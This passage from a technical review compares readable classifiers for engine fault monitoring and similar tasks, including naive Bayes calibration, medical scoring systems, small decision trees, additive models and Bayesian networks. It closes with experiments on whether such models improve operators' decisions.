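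Smoothing can cause its own problems when classes differ greatly in size. Suppose a company has records of 3,000 healthy engines and 20 faulty ones, and an indicator has never been positive on any of them. Smoothing estimates the probability of a positive reading as 1/3,002 for healthy engines and 1/22 for faulty ones. The first positive reading therefore adds seven points in favour of a fault, although the company has no evidence about what it means. Adding imaginary counts in proportion to the size of each class avoids this.

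Agarwal and Hudson had the same problem with their classifier, which gives far more weight to probabilities near 0 and 1. They limited how extreme an estimate could be, based on the number of training cases behind it and a guess at how many of those cases might be wrong. If one of the 50 cases behind an estimate might be wrong, for instance, the estimate is kept between 2% and 98%. An operator might find that rule easier to accept than adding imaginary engines to the data.

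### The base rate, and how copies defeat it

With the priors in the worked example, if only confu(2,3) is positive, the probability that the engine has a fault is 98%. If instead one engine in 1,000 is faulty and the three types of fault are equally common, the same result gives a probability of 6%, for the reasons explained at the beginning of the report.

Naive Bayes makes the base rate easy to correct, because the prior is a separate term in the sum. Changing the base rate from one in two to one in 1,000 subtracts 9.96 points from every engine's fault score and leaves the weights unchanged. On a nomogram, a designer would only have to reprint the bottom scale.

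The correction works only if the weights are right, and near-copies distort them. This table gives the fault probability that naive Bayes would report.

| Positive indicators | Half of engines faulty | One engine in 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| confu(2,3) | 98% | 6% |
| confu(2,3) and two more U-test indicators | 99.999% | 99% |

If the two extra indicators are pure copies, the second row should match the first. In the left column, the error would hardly matter, since the operator would investigate the engine either way. In the right column, it makes an alert that is false 16 times out of 17 look nearly certain. A test on balanced data, such as the Snecma group's, can't reveal this.

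### The right class with the wrong probability

Domingos and Pazzani showed in 1997 that naive Bayes usually classifies well even when features are far from independent, according to *Learning optimal Bayesian prior probabilities from data* (2021). The classifier chooses the class with the highest score, so it is right whenever the correct class scores highest, even if the probability it gives is grossly inaccurate.

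Suppose that two classes are equally common and that the classifier counts every piece of evidence three times. The total is then three times what it should be, so the probability is far too extreme, but the total keeps its sign and the class doesn't change. With a low base rate, the classifier triples the evidence but not the prior, so the total can cross zero, as it did in the table above.

*The Optimality of Naive Bayes* (Zhang, 2004) adds that dependence between features does not harm the choice of class if it is spread evenly over the classes, or if the dependences among different features cancel out. The U-test indicators are a fair example of an even spread. Their overlap exaggerates the evidence for a jump and for a trend by nearly the same amount, so three of them together favour a jump over a trend by only 1.09 to 1, compared with 1.03 to 1 for the first alone. Almost all of the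 exaggeration is in the comparison with healthy engines, which decides whether there is an alert.

For an operator, the predicted probability matters as well as the class. Cooper (2013), in *A Bayesian Network Classifier that Combines a Finite Mixture Model*, points out that a classifier can classify accurately even when its probabilities are badly wrong, and that wrong probabilities can lead to poor decisions when some mistakes are more serious than others.

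Suppose that missing a jump costs an airline 50 times as much as an inspection. Inspecting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a jump is above 2%. If jumps and healthy signals are equally common and confu(2,3) is negative, the chance of a jump is 2.8%, so the airline should inspect. If the two plain U-test indicators are also negative, naive Bayes gives a chance of 0.002%, and the airline does not inspect. The classifier labels the engine healthy in both cases, which is probably correct. But if the two extra indicators are just copies of confu(2,3), the chance of a jump is still 2.8%, and the airline is wrong to skip the inspection.

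### Recalibration

A classifier is well calibrated if events it assigns a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. Developers can check this by grouping past cases by predicted probability and counting how many in each group were faulty. If the predicted probabilities are too extreme, they can fit a correction.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers. It multiplies the points total by one number and adds the other. If a classifier has in effect counted everything three times, the best multiplier will be about one third. The odds of 160,000 to 1, which are 17.3 points, would shrink to 5.8 points, or 55 to 1. That is much closer to the 94 to 1 that the first indicator justifies.

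Isotonic regression instead fits a staircase that never goes down, and so can follow any shape. Beta calibration, according to *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization* (2026), suits distortions that are worse at one end of the scale than the other. It turns a stated probability p into a corrected probability q by

log(q / (1 − q)) = a × log(p) + b × log(1 − p) + c

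where a, b and c come from the data. With a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0, nothing changes. That project resembles Snecma's, since its developers turned clinical measurements into yes-or-no features and gave them to naive Bayes. They added the correction because they expected naive Bayes to be overconfident, fitted it on the training cases only, and judged it on cases they had held back.

Some methods correct probabilities differently for different groups of cases. *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) compares one such method, calibration trees, with simpler ones on naive Bayes. The trees matched or significantly beat Platt scaling on every data set. They usually beat isotonic regression too, though it did better on three data sets.

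The choice of correction depends on readability as well as accuracy, because the operator has to read the corrected result. Platt scaling is the easiest for operators to follow. Multiplying the total by one third is the same as multiplying every weight by one third, so the points still add up to the reported probability. With the other methods, the points no longer add up to the probability on the screen.

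Recalibration is also limited because, whatever curve is used, it depends only on the total score. It applies the same correction to 17 points from three copies of a U test as to 17 points from a U test, a vibration reading and an oil reading that are independent. The fault probability will still be too extreme for the first engine and not extreme enough for the second. Fitting a correction for rare faults also takes a good number of real faults, which engine makers lack.

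An alternative is logistic regression, which has the same form as naive Bayes, with one weight per feature, but fits all the weights together and doesn't assume independence. *Posterior calibration and exploratory analysis for natural language processing models* (2015) gives the lack of an independence assumption as a reason logistic regression might be better calibrated. Features that are near-copies of each other then split the weight that naive Bayes would give in full to each. But the weights lose the simple meaning they have in naive Bayes, where each is the ratio of two percentages that an operator can look up.

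### Abdominal pain in Leeds

Doctors used this kind of classifier long before engine makers considered it. In 1971 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds tested one on 304 patients who came to Leeds General Infirmary with sudden abdominal pain. The program used Bayes' rule to choose among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and "non-specific" pain with no apparent cause. It worked from the symptoms and signs that the registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, recorded on first seeing the patient. The researchers then compared the program's and the doctors' diagnoses with the final diagnosis, which was often made during an operation.

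| Who made the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| House surgeons (the most junior) | 72.2% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| Most senior doctor to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Program | 91.8% |

The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, compared with 75 for the senior doctors. It mistook six cases of non-specific pain for appendicitis, while the senior doctors made that mistake 27 times, and more than 20 patients had unnecessary operations.

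These conditions were much easier than those in engine monitoring. Nearly half the patients had non-specific pain and 28% had appendicitis, so the main classes were common. The list of seven diagnoses covered more than 95% of patients. Eight patients had something else, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, and the program could not diagnose them correctly because naive Bayes always divides 100% among the classes on its list. An engine with a new kind of fault would likewise get a confident but wrong label.

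According to Hasman, in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the team also checked whether different doctors recorded each symptom in the same way and dropped the items on which they disagreed. When it filled the probability table with doctors' estimates instead of counts from real patients, the program performed significantly worse. That result is discouraging for any engine maker that hopes to replace missing fault records with expert estimates.

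This trial showed that the program could outperform the doctors, but they never saw its output, so the trial did not show whether it could help them.

### What later trials found

Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested a diagnostic program in eight British hospitals with more than 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor's diagnosis was right 45.6% of the time in a baseline period and 65.3% in a later period when doctors could use the program. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. The death rate fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, but that could have been chance.

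A before-and-after comparison can't prove that the program caused the improvement, and there is evidence from the trial that much of it had other causes. In four of the hospitals, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Paper forms that listed what to ask and examine raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7% without any computer. Forms and computer together raised it to 64.8%, so more than half the gain came from the forms.

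The program itself was right in 68.2% of the cases that doctors entered, far below the 91.8% in Leeds. Those cases left out patients whose diagnosis seemed obvious, and adding them back raised the figure only to just over 70%. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, reported worse results from 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program was right in 48–59% of cases and an amended version in 56–62%, while the doctors were right in 65%. Sutton concluded that systems based on Bayes' formula had no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain.

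Hasman gives two reasons why such a program works poorly when moved to another hospital. Hospitals receive different mixes of patients, depending on whom local doctors refer, which changes the priors. Doctors in different places also use the same words for different findings, which changes the conditional probabilities. An engine maker could have both problems when it moves a classifier from one airline's fleet to another's, although sensors are more consistent than doctors' descriptions.

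Clyma and Lancaster (1993), in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain*, report that seven health districts in north-west England introduced the system in 1987, and only two still used it routinely a year later. Part of the problem was that the desktop version took about five minutes per patient, which Hasman considers far too long for a doctor who sees 15 to 20 patients a day.

Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, reviewed 32 studies of the accuracy of such tools, including the Leeds type. The tools raised 38% fewer false alarms than unaided doctors but may have missed about a third more cases, although the difference in missed cases could be due to chance. The diagnostic odds ratio, which combines the detection rate and the false-alarm rate in one number, was about eight times as high at hospitals where the tools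 were developed as at independent hospitals. It was also three times as high when developers tested their own tool. Both of these favourable conditions apply to the Snecma group's results, since the group tested its own classifier on data from its own simulator.

Liu and colleagues found only one randomised trial of the tools' effects, with 5,193 patients. Doctors with decision support admitted 34–39% of patients to hospital, compared with 43% for doctors without it, but burst appendixes and unnecessary operations were about as common in every group.

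Sutton's review *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989) attributed much of the benefit to the structured forms and some to the feedback doctors received on their accuracy. Liu and colleagues estimate that a paper checklist is 100 to 900 times as cost-effective as a computer tool. An engine maker testing a readable classifier should therefore give one group of operators only the list of indicators, to find out how much the classifier's verdict adds.

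## Other readable models: scoring systems, small trees, additive models and Bayesian networks

A scoring system, or risk score, is a classifier in the form of a checklist, with points for each item and a table that converts the total into a risk. The idea goes back at least to a 1928 model of parole violations. Doctors use the CHADS₂ score to estimate the risk of a stroke. It gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of at least 75, and two points for an earlier stroke. The risk rises from 1.9% at zero points to 18.2% at six.

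### How a program chooses the points

A panel of experts picked the items and points for CHADS₂. Other developers fit a logistic regression and round its weights to whole numbers, but this can produce a bad model. A weight of 0.4 rounds to 0, for example, which drops the item. When Ustun and Rudin (2016) tried this on records of a bank's telemarketing calls in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, rounding removed every item and left all customers with the same predicted risk.

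Their own method, RiskSLIM, looks for the best whole-number points directly. Let s be a case's total points, including a fixed starting value, and let y be +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The program minimises

average of log(1 + e^(−y × s)) + C₀ × (number of items used)

and allows only small whole numbers as points, such as −5 to 5. The first part penalises confident mistakes. A case with a total of 3 adds only 0.05 to the sum if the event happened, but 3.05 if it didn't. The second part keeps the sheet short, because an item stays only if it improves the fit by more than C₀.

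The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The points work like the weights of evidence in naive Bayes, except that the program sets them jointly and doesn't assume that the items are independent.

Ten items with 11 possible values each give 26 billion possible sheets. The program splits these into groups and calculates the best result each group could contain. It discards a group if that result is worse than the best sheet found so far. When no groups are left, it has proved that its sheet is the best one allowed. If the developer stops it early, it reports how far from the best the sheet could be. Ustun and Rudin ran it for 20 minutes on each of six data sets, with a limit of five items. It finished the proof on two, and the remaining gap on the other four was between 3.5% and 28%.

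The proof is useful when a short sheet performs poorly, because the developer then knows that the length limit is the cause and can decide whether to relax it. Developers can also add conditions, such as a rule that an earlier seizure must never lower the predicted risk. A similar rule for asthma would have kept the dangerous pattern out of the pneumonia model.

### Predicting seizures in hospital

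Patients with brain injuries can have seizures that nobody notices without an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Continuous EEG is expensive, so hospitals have to decide whom to monitor and for how long. Ustun and Rudin worked with Massachusetts General Hospital on a score for this purpose. They used 5,427 recordings from 41 hospitals, with 87 possible inputs. Seizures occurred in 12.5% of cases. The result was 2HELPS2B, whose name is a reminder of its six items:

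| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| A rhythmic or repeating pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| Repeating patterns on one side of the brain, or on both sides independently | 1 |
| Fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of those patterns | 1 |
| An earlier seizure, or a recent suspected one | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A patient with an earlier seizure and brief rhythmic discharges scores three points, which corresponds to a 50% seizure risk. A neurologist can check the total in seconds, but recognising the patterns takes training. Experts do the difficult work before the score is calculated, much as Snecma's engineers did when they designed their indicators.

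Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score*, tested the score on 2,111 new patients at six centres in the United States and Belgium.

| Points | Predicted risk | Seizures in the original data | Seizures in the new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
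| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

The score performed almost as well in the new patients, 22% of whom had seizures. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.80, compared with 0.82 in the original data. Struck had also led the study that introduced the score, so the test was not fully independent.

The researchers then calculated the score from the first hour of EEG alone, leaving out patients who had a seizure during that hour. About 40% had no points, and 3.1% of them had a seizure in the following 72 hours, so the researchers consider one hour of monitoring enough for this group. They recommend 12 hours for one point and at least 24 hours for two or more. These recommendations apply to patients whose doctors had already ordered long monitoring, and the researchers say this selection is probably the study's largest limitation.

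An independent test used much shorter recordings. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, scored 670 recordings from a hospital in Taiwan, most 20 to 30 minutes long. Seizures occurred within 24 hours after 12% of the recordings with one point and after all five with four or more. Because there were only five, that result is compatible with a true risk as low as 55%. No seizure followed a recording with zero points, but the study counted convulsive seizures, so it could have missed the silent ones that the score is meant to find.

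The seizure data also show how much accuracy a short scoring sheet loses. A logistic regression with 26 inputs had an area under the curve of 0.845, 2HELPS2B had 0.819, and a version restricted to four easily checked inputs had 0.801. Under the same restrictions, the rounding methods reached only about 0.75, so much of the apparent accuracy loss from readability came from the way developers rounded.

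Scoring systems fail when the meaning of one item depends on another, because each item always adds the same number of points. Near-duplicate indicators cause less trouble than in naive Bayes, since a second copy lengthens the score sheet without improving the fit. But they slow the search, because many score sheets are then equally good, and the choice of which copy to keep is arbitrary. A developer would probably have to remove many of Snecma's 810 indicators before the search. The original seizure data also contained about 680 positive cases, far more than most engine makers have for any fault.

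### Small trees for power grids

Unlike a scoring sheet, a decision tree can make one item matter only when another is present. Power engineers have long used trees to judge grid security, the grid's ability to keep running after losing a line or a generator. They simulate many such failures, label each starting condition as secure or insecure, and train a tree to separate the two. The branches give operators limits to respect, such as a maximum flow on one line while a certain generator is off.

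Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, used a tree to run a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. When a line is close to its limit, the controller can relieve it by changing how equipment is connected inside a substation. It chooses from 219 actions every five minutes.

They trained a neural network by trial and error, then recorded its choices when at least one line carried more than 85% of its limit. They trained a decision tree and a random forest to imitate those choices, and ran each controller on 100 new three-week episodes.

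| Controller | Questions in the whole model | Agreement with the network's first choice | Episodes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | None | – | 3 |
| Neural network | – | – | 37 |
| Random forest, 100 trees | About 95,000 | 63% | 59 |
| Decision tree, 100 leaves | 99 | 78% | 59 |

The tree performed as well as the forest with a thousandth of the questions, and both did better than the network used to train them. The researchers suggest this is because the network was only partly trained and sometimes picked a poor action at random, whereas the tree always chooses the same action in the same situation.

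The task was also simpler than its 219 possible actions suggest. The network mostly chose one of two actions, and one branch near the top of the tree, which selects the more common one, covers 90% of the training examples. The result therefore shows that a small tree can be enough when good control needs only a few recurring actions, but it is little evidence that one would be enough for a national grid.

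In one episode it completed, the tree briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, so the episode counted as a success. Total reward and survival time can fail to show such overloads, which a human operator would want to know about.

Dmitruka and Freivalds don't consider the tree certified for safety. They ask for hard filters that block dangerous actions, checks of what would happen if another component failed, a way to detect uncertainty, and a switch to conservative operation in unfamiliar conditions. Even a controller that people can read still needs the filters and the fallback, which resemble the "safety bag" in IEC 61508, a safeguard that doesn't depend on knowing how the system works internally.

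The network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, but reading the tree showed that its rules rely mainly on how the substations are connected. Operators think about switching in terms of these connections, so the rules make sense to them. But the same connections can occur under very different loads, and the tree may then choose badly.

An operator who spends ten seconds on each question would need three of the five available minutes to follow a decision through all 18 levels. Most decisions take far fewer steps.

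### Small trees for turbine repairs

*Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, developed with Siemens Energy, for engineers who examine used gas-turbine parts. The work seems to date from about 2022. When the repair manual doesn't cover a defect, a tree trained on earlier expert decisions recommends using the part as it is, repairing it or scrapping it. An engineer can overrule the recommendation, and the system keeps the correction for retraining.

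To err on the side of caution, the program recommends the most serious option whose probability exceeds a threshold, even if a less serious option is more probable. For example, if the tree gives a 40% probability for using the part, 22% for repairing it and 38% for scrapping it, the program recommends scrapping at a threshold of 30%. On the company's data, this rule cut the share of recommendations that were too optimistic from 8.0% to 5.0%. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of correct calls, fell by only half a point to 88.5%.

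Developers could add the same rule to any classifier that produces probabilities. Zhu and colleagues don't report the size of their trees, so their claim that engineers can understand the trees is hard to judge. Each split divides the training data, so a tree with 100 leaves and 1,000 training examples has ten examples per leaf on average, too few for a trustworthy probability. When two inputs are nearly identical, a tree uses whichever separates the training data slightly better and may switch to the other after retraining.

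### Additive models

A tree turns a temperature into a yes-or-no question, and an operator may care about the difference between slightly and dangerously hot. Additive models, the family that includes the newer pneumonia models, keep the full scale. Zapata Gonzalez describes them as a linear regression whose straight lines have become curves:

log-odds of a fault = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_k(x_k)

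Each f is a curve for one feature. The operator finds the engine's temperature on the horizontal axis, reads the number of points off the curve, does the same for the other features and adds up the points. The operator can use the same charts to understand a single alert or the whole model.

The explainable boosting machine is a widely used version. It builds its curves from many tiny trees:

1. All curves start flat.
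2. The program fits a small tree that uses only the first feature and adds a small fraction of its output to that feature's curve.
3. It does the same for the second feature, working on the errors that remain, and so on through the list.
4. It repeats the cycle, often thousands of times.

The program then adds up all the trees for each feature, which leaves one staircase-shaped curve per feature. Nobody has to read the trees.

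Curves alone can't show that two features matter only in combination. Suppose that rising oil temperature is harmless and falling oil pressure is harmless, but both together deserve six points. The program can add a pairwise term, which is a small table or heat map for two features at once. If the four combinations are equally common, the display looks like this:

| Engine | Baseline | Temperature | Pressure | Pair | Total |
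|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| Temperature rising | 1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Pressure falling | 1.5 | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Both signs | 1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 | 6 |

The parts are hard to read even though the totals are right. An operator who looks only at the temperature curve would wrongly conclude that a rise always adds to the risk. Zapata Gonzalez warns that additive models become difficult to interpret when variables interact. With 20 features there are 190 possible pairs, so developers normally keep only the few strongest interactions.

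Correlated features cause a different problem. If two sensors always rise together and should add four points in total, the data can't determine how to divide the points, because curves worth 4 and 0, 2 and 2, or even 10 and −6 all give the same predictions. The boosting program adjusts the curves in turn, in small steps, so it ends up near 2 and 2. That protects the total a little if one sensor fails, but each chart then understates how serious the change is, so an operator should read the charts of such sensors together.

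Additive models also answer "what if" questions badly when one feature affects another. For example, reducing thrust lowers the turbine temperature, so an operator who moves along the thrust curve but leaves the temperature unchanged gets a prediction for an impossible engine state. Zapata Gonzalez proposes first drawing a graph of causes, then fitting a separate additive model for each variable with only its direct causes as inputs. A change in thrust then passes through the temperature model before reaching the prediction. The results depend on the graph. Experts have to draw or check it, and no test can fully confirm it.

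### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents probabilities with a graph. Each node is a variable, such as a fault or a test result, and arrows lead from it to the variables that depend on it. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the matching entry from each table gives the probability of a complete set of values. Naive Bayes is the special case where the class is the only parent of every indicator.

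Adding an arrow between two indicators in a Bayesian network removes the assumption that they are independent. For example, a positive result on one of Snecma's U-test indicators favours a jump over a healthy signal by 94 to 1, and a positive result on another by 36 to 1. If both are positive, naive Bayes combines them into about 3,400 to 1. With an arrow from the first indicator to the second, the model can account for how often the second is positive when the first is. If that were 99% of the time for jumps and 95% for healthy signals, the second result would multiply the odds by only 0.99/0.95, giving a total of 98 to 1.

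The correction needs more data. Only about 31 of the group's 3,000 healthy signals triggered the first indicator, so the 95% would be estimated from those few cases. The tables also double in size with each additional yes-or-no parent, so an indicator with ten such parents needs 1,024 probabilities for every class. The designer therefore has to choose a few important arrows and leave out the rest.

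Experts can supply the arrows because they know which tests share readings and which faults cause which symptoms. They can also estimate probabilities where records are missing, although such estimates worked poorly in Leeds.

### Influence diagrams and plant alarms

An influence diagram adds two kinds of node to a Bayesian network. Decision nodes hold the actions available to the operator, and utility nodes hold the value or cost of each outcome. For an action a, possible states h and evidence ε, the expected utility is

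EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | ε), summed over every state h

and the program recommends the action with the highest value.

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) built such a diagram for a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a tank fails. Nitrogen stops flowing in while a pump keeps running, so the pressure drops and the tank could implode. The diagram divides the pressure into intervals, links dangerous intervals to consequences such as implosion, and gives each consequence a cost. It repeats this structure for each time step, with arrows from the pressure at one step to the pressure at the next.

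The following made-up figures show how the recommendation changes with the evidence. An implosion costs 1,000, and slowing the pump costs 20 in lost production.

| Action | Risk if the nitrogen supply works | Expected cost | Risk if the supply has failed | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 100 | 10% | 100 |
| Open the nitrogen valve by hand | 1% | 10 | 10% | 100 |
| Slow the pump | 0.5% | 25 | 0.5% | 25 |

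An operator who disagrees with a recommendation can see whether the disagreement is about a probability or a cost. The other models in this section do not show costs.

The diagram also detects faults by looking for readings that don't belong together. The 2023 preprint of the same paper defines the conflict between readings ε₁ to ε_n as

conflict = log [ P(ε₁) × … × P(ε_n) / P(ε₁, …, ε_n) ]

A positive value means that the readings occur together less often than they would by chance. Suppose the control system calls for nitrogen 20% of the time and the pressure is low 10% of the time. By chance, both would happen 2% of the time, but in the model they coincide only 0.1% of the time because nitrogen normally raises the pressure. The ratio of 2% to 0.1% is 20, so there is a conflict. The program then adds each possible fault to the evidence. If a failed valve has a probability of 0.1% and would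 produce both readings half the time, the ratio falls to 0.04. Its logarithm is negative, so the failed valve explains the conflict.

If no listed fault explains a conflict, a designer could warn the operator that something is wrong without naming a cause, but naive Bayes provides no such warning.

Only part of the plant system is readable. A separate program, trained by deep reinforcement learning, refines the diagram's recommendation into a more precise procedure, and its neural network is as opaque as any other. The diagram's recommendations also depend on its arrows, intervals and costs being right. A wrong cost can make a bad action look best even if every probability is correct.

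Drawing the structure by hand is slow, and *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Industrial Automation* (2026) proposes learning it from plant records. The model is a set of finite-state machines, each listing the states a subsystem can be in and how often it moves from one to another. An operator could trace a forecast back to the transitions behind it. The paper applies the method to a town's heating and hot-water system, using 2,106 hourly measurements of 55 signals. Even if each signal had only two levels, there would be about 36 million billion possible states, so the method first groups signals that move together. It also looks for signals that predict others one or six hours later. These links may come from a shared cause, such as cold weather, and the paper recommends confirming them by experiment in a simulator where possible.

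### How the models compare

An engine maker with thirty confirmed examples of a fault can't reliably fit most of these models from data alone. Models that experts can fill in or check are better suited to this case, such as a Bayesian network or a short scoring sheet with points set by a panel. The table includes the two classifiers from the Snecma studies for comparison.

| Model | What the operator reads | Explains one case or the whole model | Near-copies among the inputs | Data needed |
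|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with importance scores | A ranking of features | Whole model | Divide or distort the scores | About 1,000 signals in Snecma's tests, half of them faulty |
| Naive Bayes | Up to about 30 indicators with points | Both | Count as fresh evidence | One probability per indicator and class |
| Scoring system | About 4 to 10 items and a risk table | Both | One copy stays, chosen arbitrarily; training slows down | Hundreds of events (about 680 for 2HELPS2B), or an expert panel |
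| Small decision tree | One path of questions | Both, if the tree is small | One copy stays and may change after retraining | Enough cases for every leaf |
| Additive model | One curve per feature and a heat map per pair | Both | Share the effect between their curves | Cases across the whole range of every feature |
| Bayesian network or influence diagram | Probabilities of faults, and the expected cost of each action | Mainly one case; the graph shows the overall structure | Extra arrows correct for the overlap | Counts or expert estimates for every combination of a node's parents |

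## Whether readable models improve operators' decisions

Advocates of readable models assume that operators who can see a classifier's reasons will notice when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in several large experiments, mostly with members of the public, by giving similar groups the same advice with or without the reasons and comparing their decisions. The most detailed control-room experiment instead tested whether people do better with an assistant than without one.

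### An assistant in a simulated chemical plant

This experiment used the simulated formaldehyde plant from the last section, where an influence diagram weighs the probable cost of each action. Ninety-two volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, trained for an hour and then spent an hour on three faults. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23, each differing from the one before in one respect.

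| Group | Alarm list | Written procedures | Assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All alarms in white | On paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | On paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Scenario 1 is the pressure-control failure from the last section, where the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In scenario 2, the main nitrogen supply fails, and the operator has to slow a pump while the backup starts. In scenario 3, a cooling control fails and sets off a flood of alarms, and the operator has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

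The assistant displays the fault, its likely consequences, and the steps to take, with exact settings. At least six papers draw on this one experiment, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* compares people who had the assistant with people who had only the on-screen procedures. The table gives average times in seconds.

| Scenario and step | Without assistant | With assistant | p-value |
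|---|---|---|---|
| 1: switch to manual control | 276 | 107 | Under 0.01 |
| 1: make the correction | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| 2: switch to manual control | 267 | 63 | Under 0.01 |
| 2: make the correction | 361 | 155 | Under 0.01 |
| 3: switch to manual control | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |

The assistant saved more than three minutes on some steps, but it helped least in the scenario with the alarm flood, where operators would most want help. For scenario 3, the paper gives a "response time" of 680 seconds with the assistant and 788 without. In their later analysis of the simulator's logs, Amazu and colleagues define response time as how long the operator kept the cooling under control, so a higher number is better. If both papers used the same measure, the assisted group did slightly worse, although the difference could be chance.

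The log analysis covers 87 of the participants. In scenario 2, the assisted group chose more accurate settings and had less severe consequences. In scenario 3, the only difference was that the assisted group acknowledged more alarms. The share of people who failed to control the fault did not differ significantly between the groups in any scenario.

Colouring the alarms by priority was the only change that significantly reduced failures, and it did so only during the alarm flood (p = 0.034). Of 31 comparisons between the white and coloured lists, seven were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. This suggests that the colours had some real effect, but not necessarily this one. The group with coloured alarms also chose less accurate settings during the flood. Still, a simple change to the alarm list did at least as much to prevent failures as a sophisticated assistant.

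### Workload and awareness

The researchers report that the assistant reduced workload, but the evidence for this is weak. Participants rated their workload on six scales after each scenario. The assisted group reported less frustration, but the groups did not differ significantly on the other five scales or the overall index.

A follow-up study, *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025), used body measurements from 41 participants. Pupils widen with mental effort, and the assisted group's pupils were about 5–9% narrower during critical alarms (p = 0.003). Pulse, skin temperature and sweating did not differ significantly. The pupil result is the strongest sign of a lighter workload, but pupils also respond to light, and the two groups looked at different parts of the screens. The analysis also seems to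 treat about 91 readings from at most 41 people as independent, which would make the p-value too small.

The researchers measured situation awareness, meaning how well operators understand what is happening and what will happen next. The groups did not differ when participants rated their own awareness afterwards, but the assisted group did clearly worse when supervisors questioned participants during the scenarios and scored their answers. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) analyses largely the same participants. Its abstract reports better awareness with the assistant, but its results show lower scores.

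Part of this drop may come from the questions, which Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) print in full in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*. When an alarm went off, supervisors asked people without the assistant which alarm needed checking first and why, but asked people with the assistant what its advice was about. The two groups' scores for that stage are therefore based on different questions, and the supervisors must have known who had the assistant. After the operator had acted, however, everyone got the same question, about what would now change in the plant and why. The assisted group scored lower on that too, so the loss of awareness is probably real.

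Eye tracking suggests how this happened. Abbas and colleagues report that during critical alarms, people with the assistant looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the written procedures. Following a procedure takes longer, but operators learn what has gone wrong by working through the troubleshooting steps.

The experiment doesn't show whether readability helped, because no group received the same advice from a program that gave no reasons. It is evidence that quick, correct advice speeds people up, but an opaque program could also have given that advice. No scenario tested how people would react to bad advice, so the experiment, like de Dombal's trial in Leeds, provides little evidence about whether people can catch a program's mistakes.

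### Clear models and their mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the effect of readability in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple model, a weighted sum of each apartment's features. Some saw the weights and others saw only the model's estimate, and the model used either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Every participant saw the same apartments and the same estimates, so any difference between groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

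In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants who saw the weights of the two-feature model were much better at guessing its predictions. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, this improvement accounts for about 13% of the variation between participants. So people were able to simulate the small model, in Lipton's sense.

Participants didn't follow the model's estimates more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have made them more accurate. On average, they did worse than the model because they adjusted estimates that were better than their own.

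The experiment also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's estimate for it was far too high because the model added $350,000 for every bathroom. People who saw the weights corrected this estimate less than people who saw only the result, although the weights showed the cause of the error. This is the opposite of what advocates of readable models expect. A second experiment, with lower prices and 750 new participants, had the same result. The effect was small, accounting for about 1% of the variation in the first experiment and 3% in the second.

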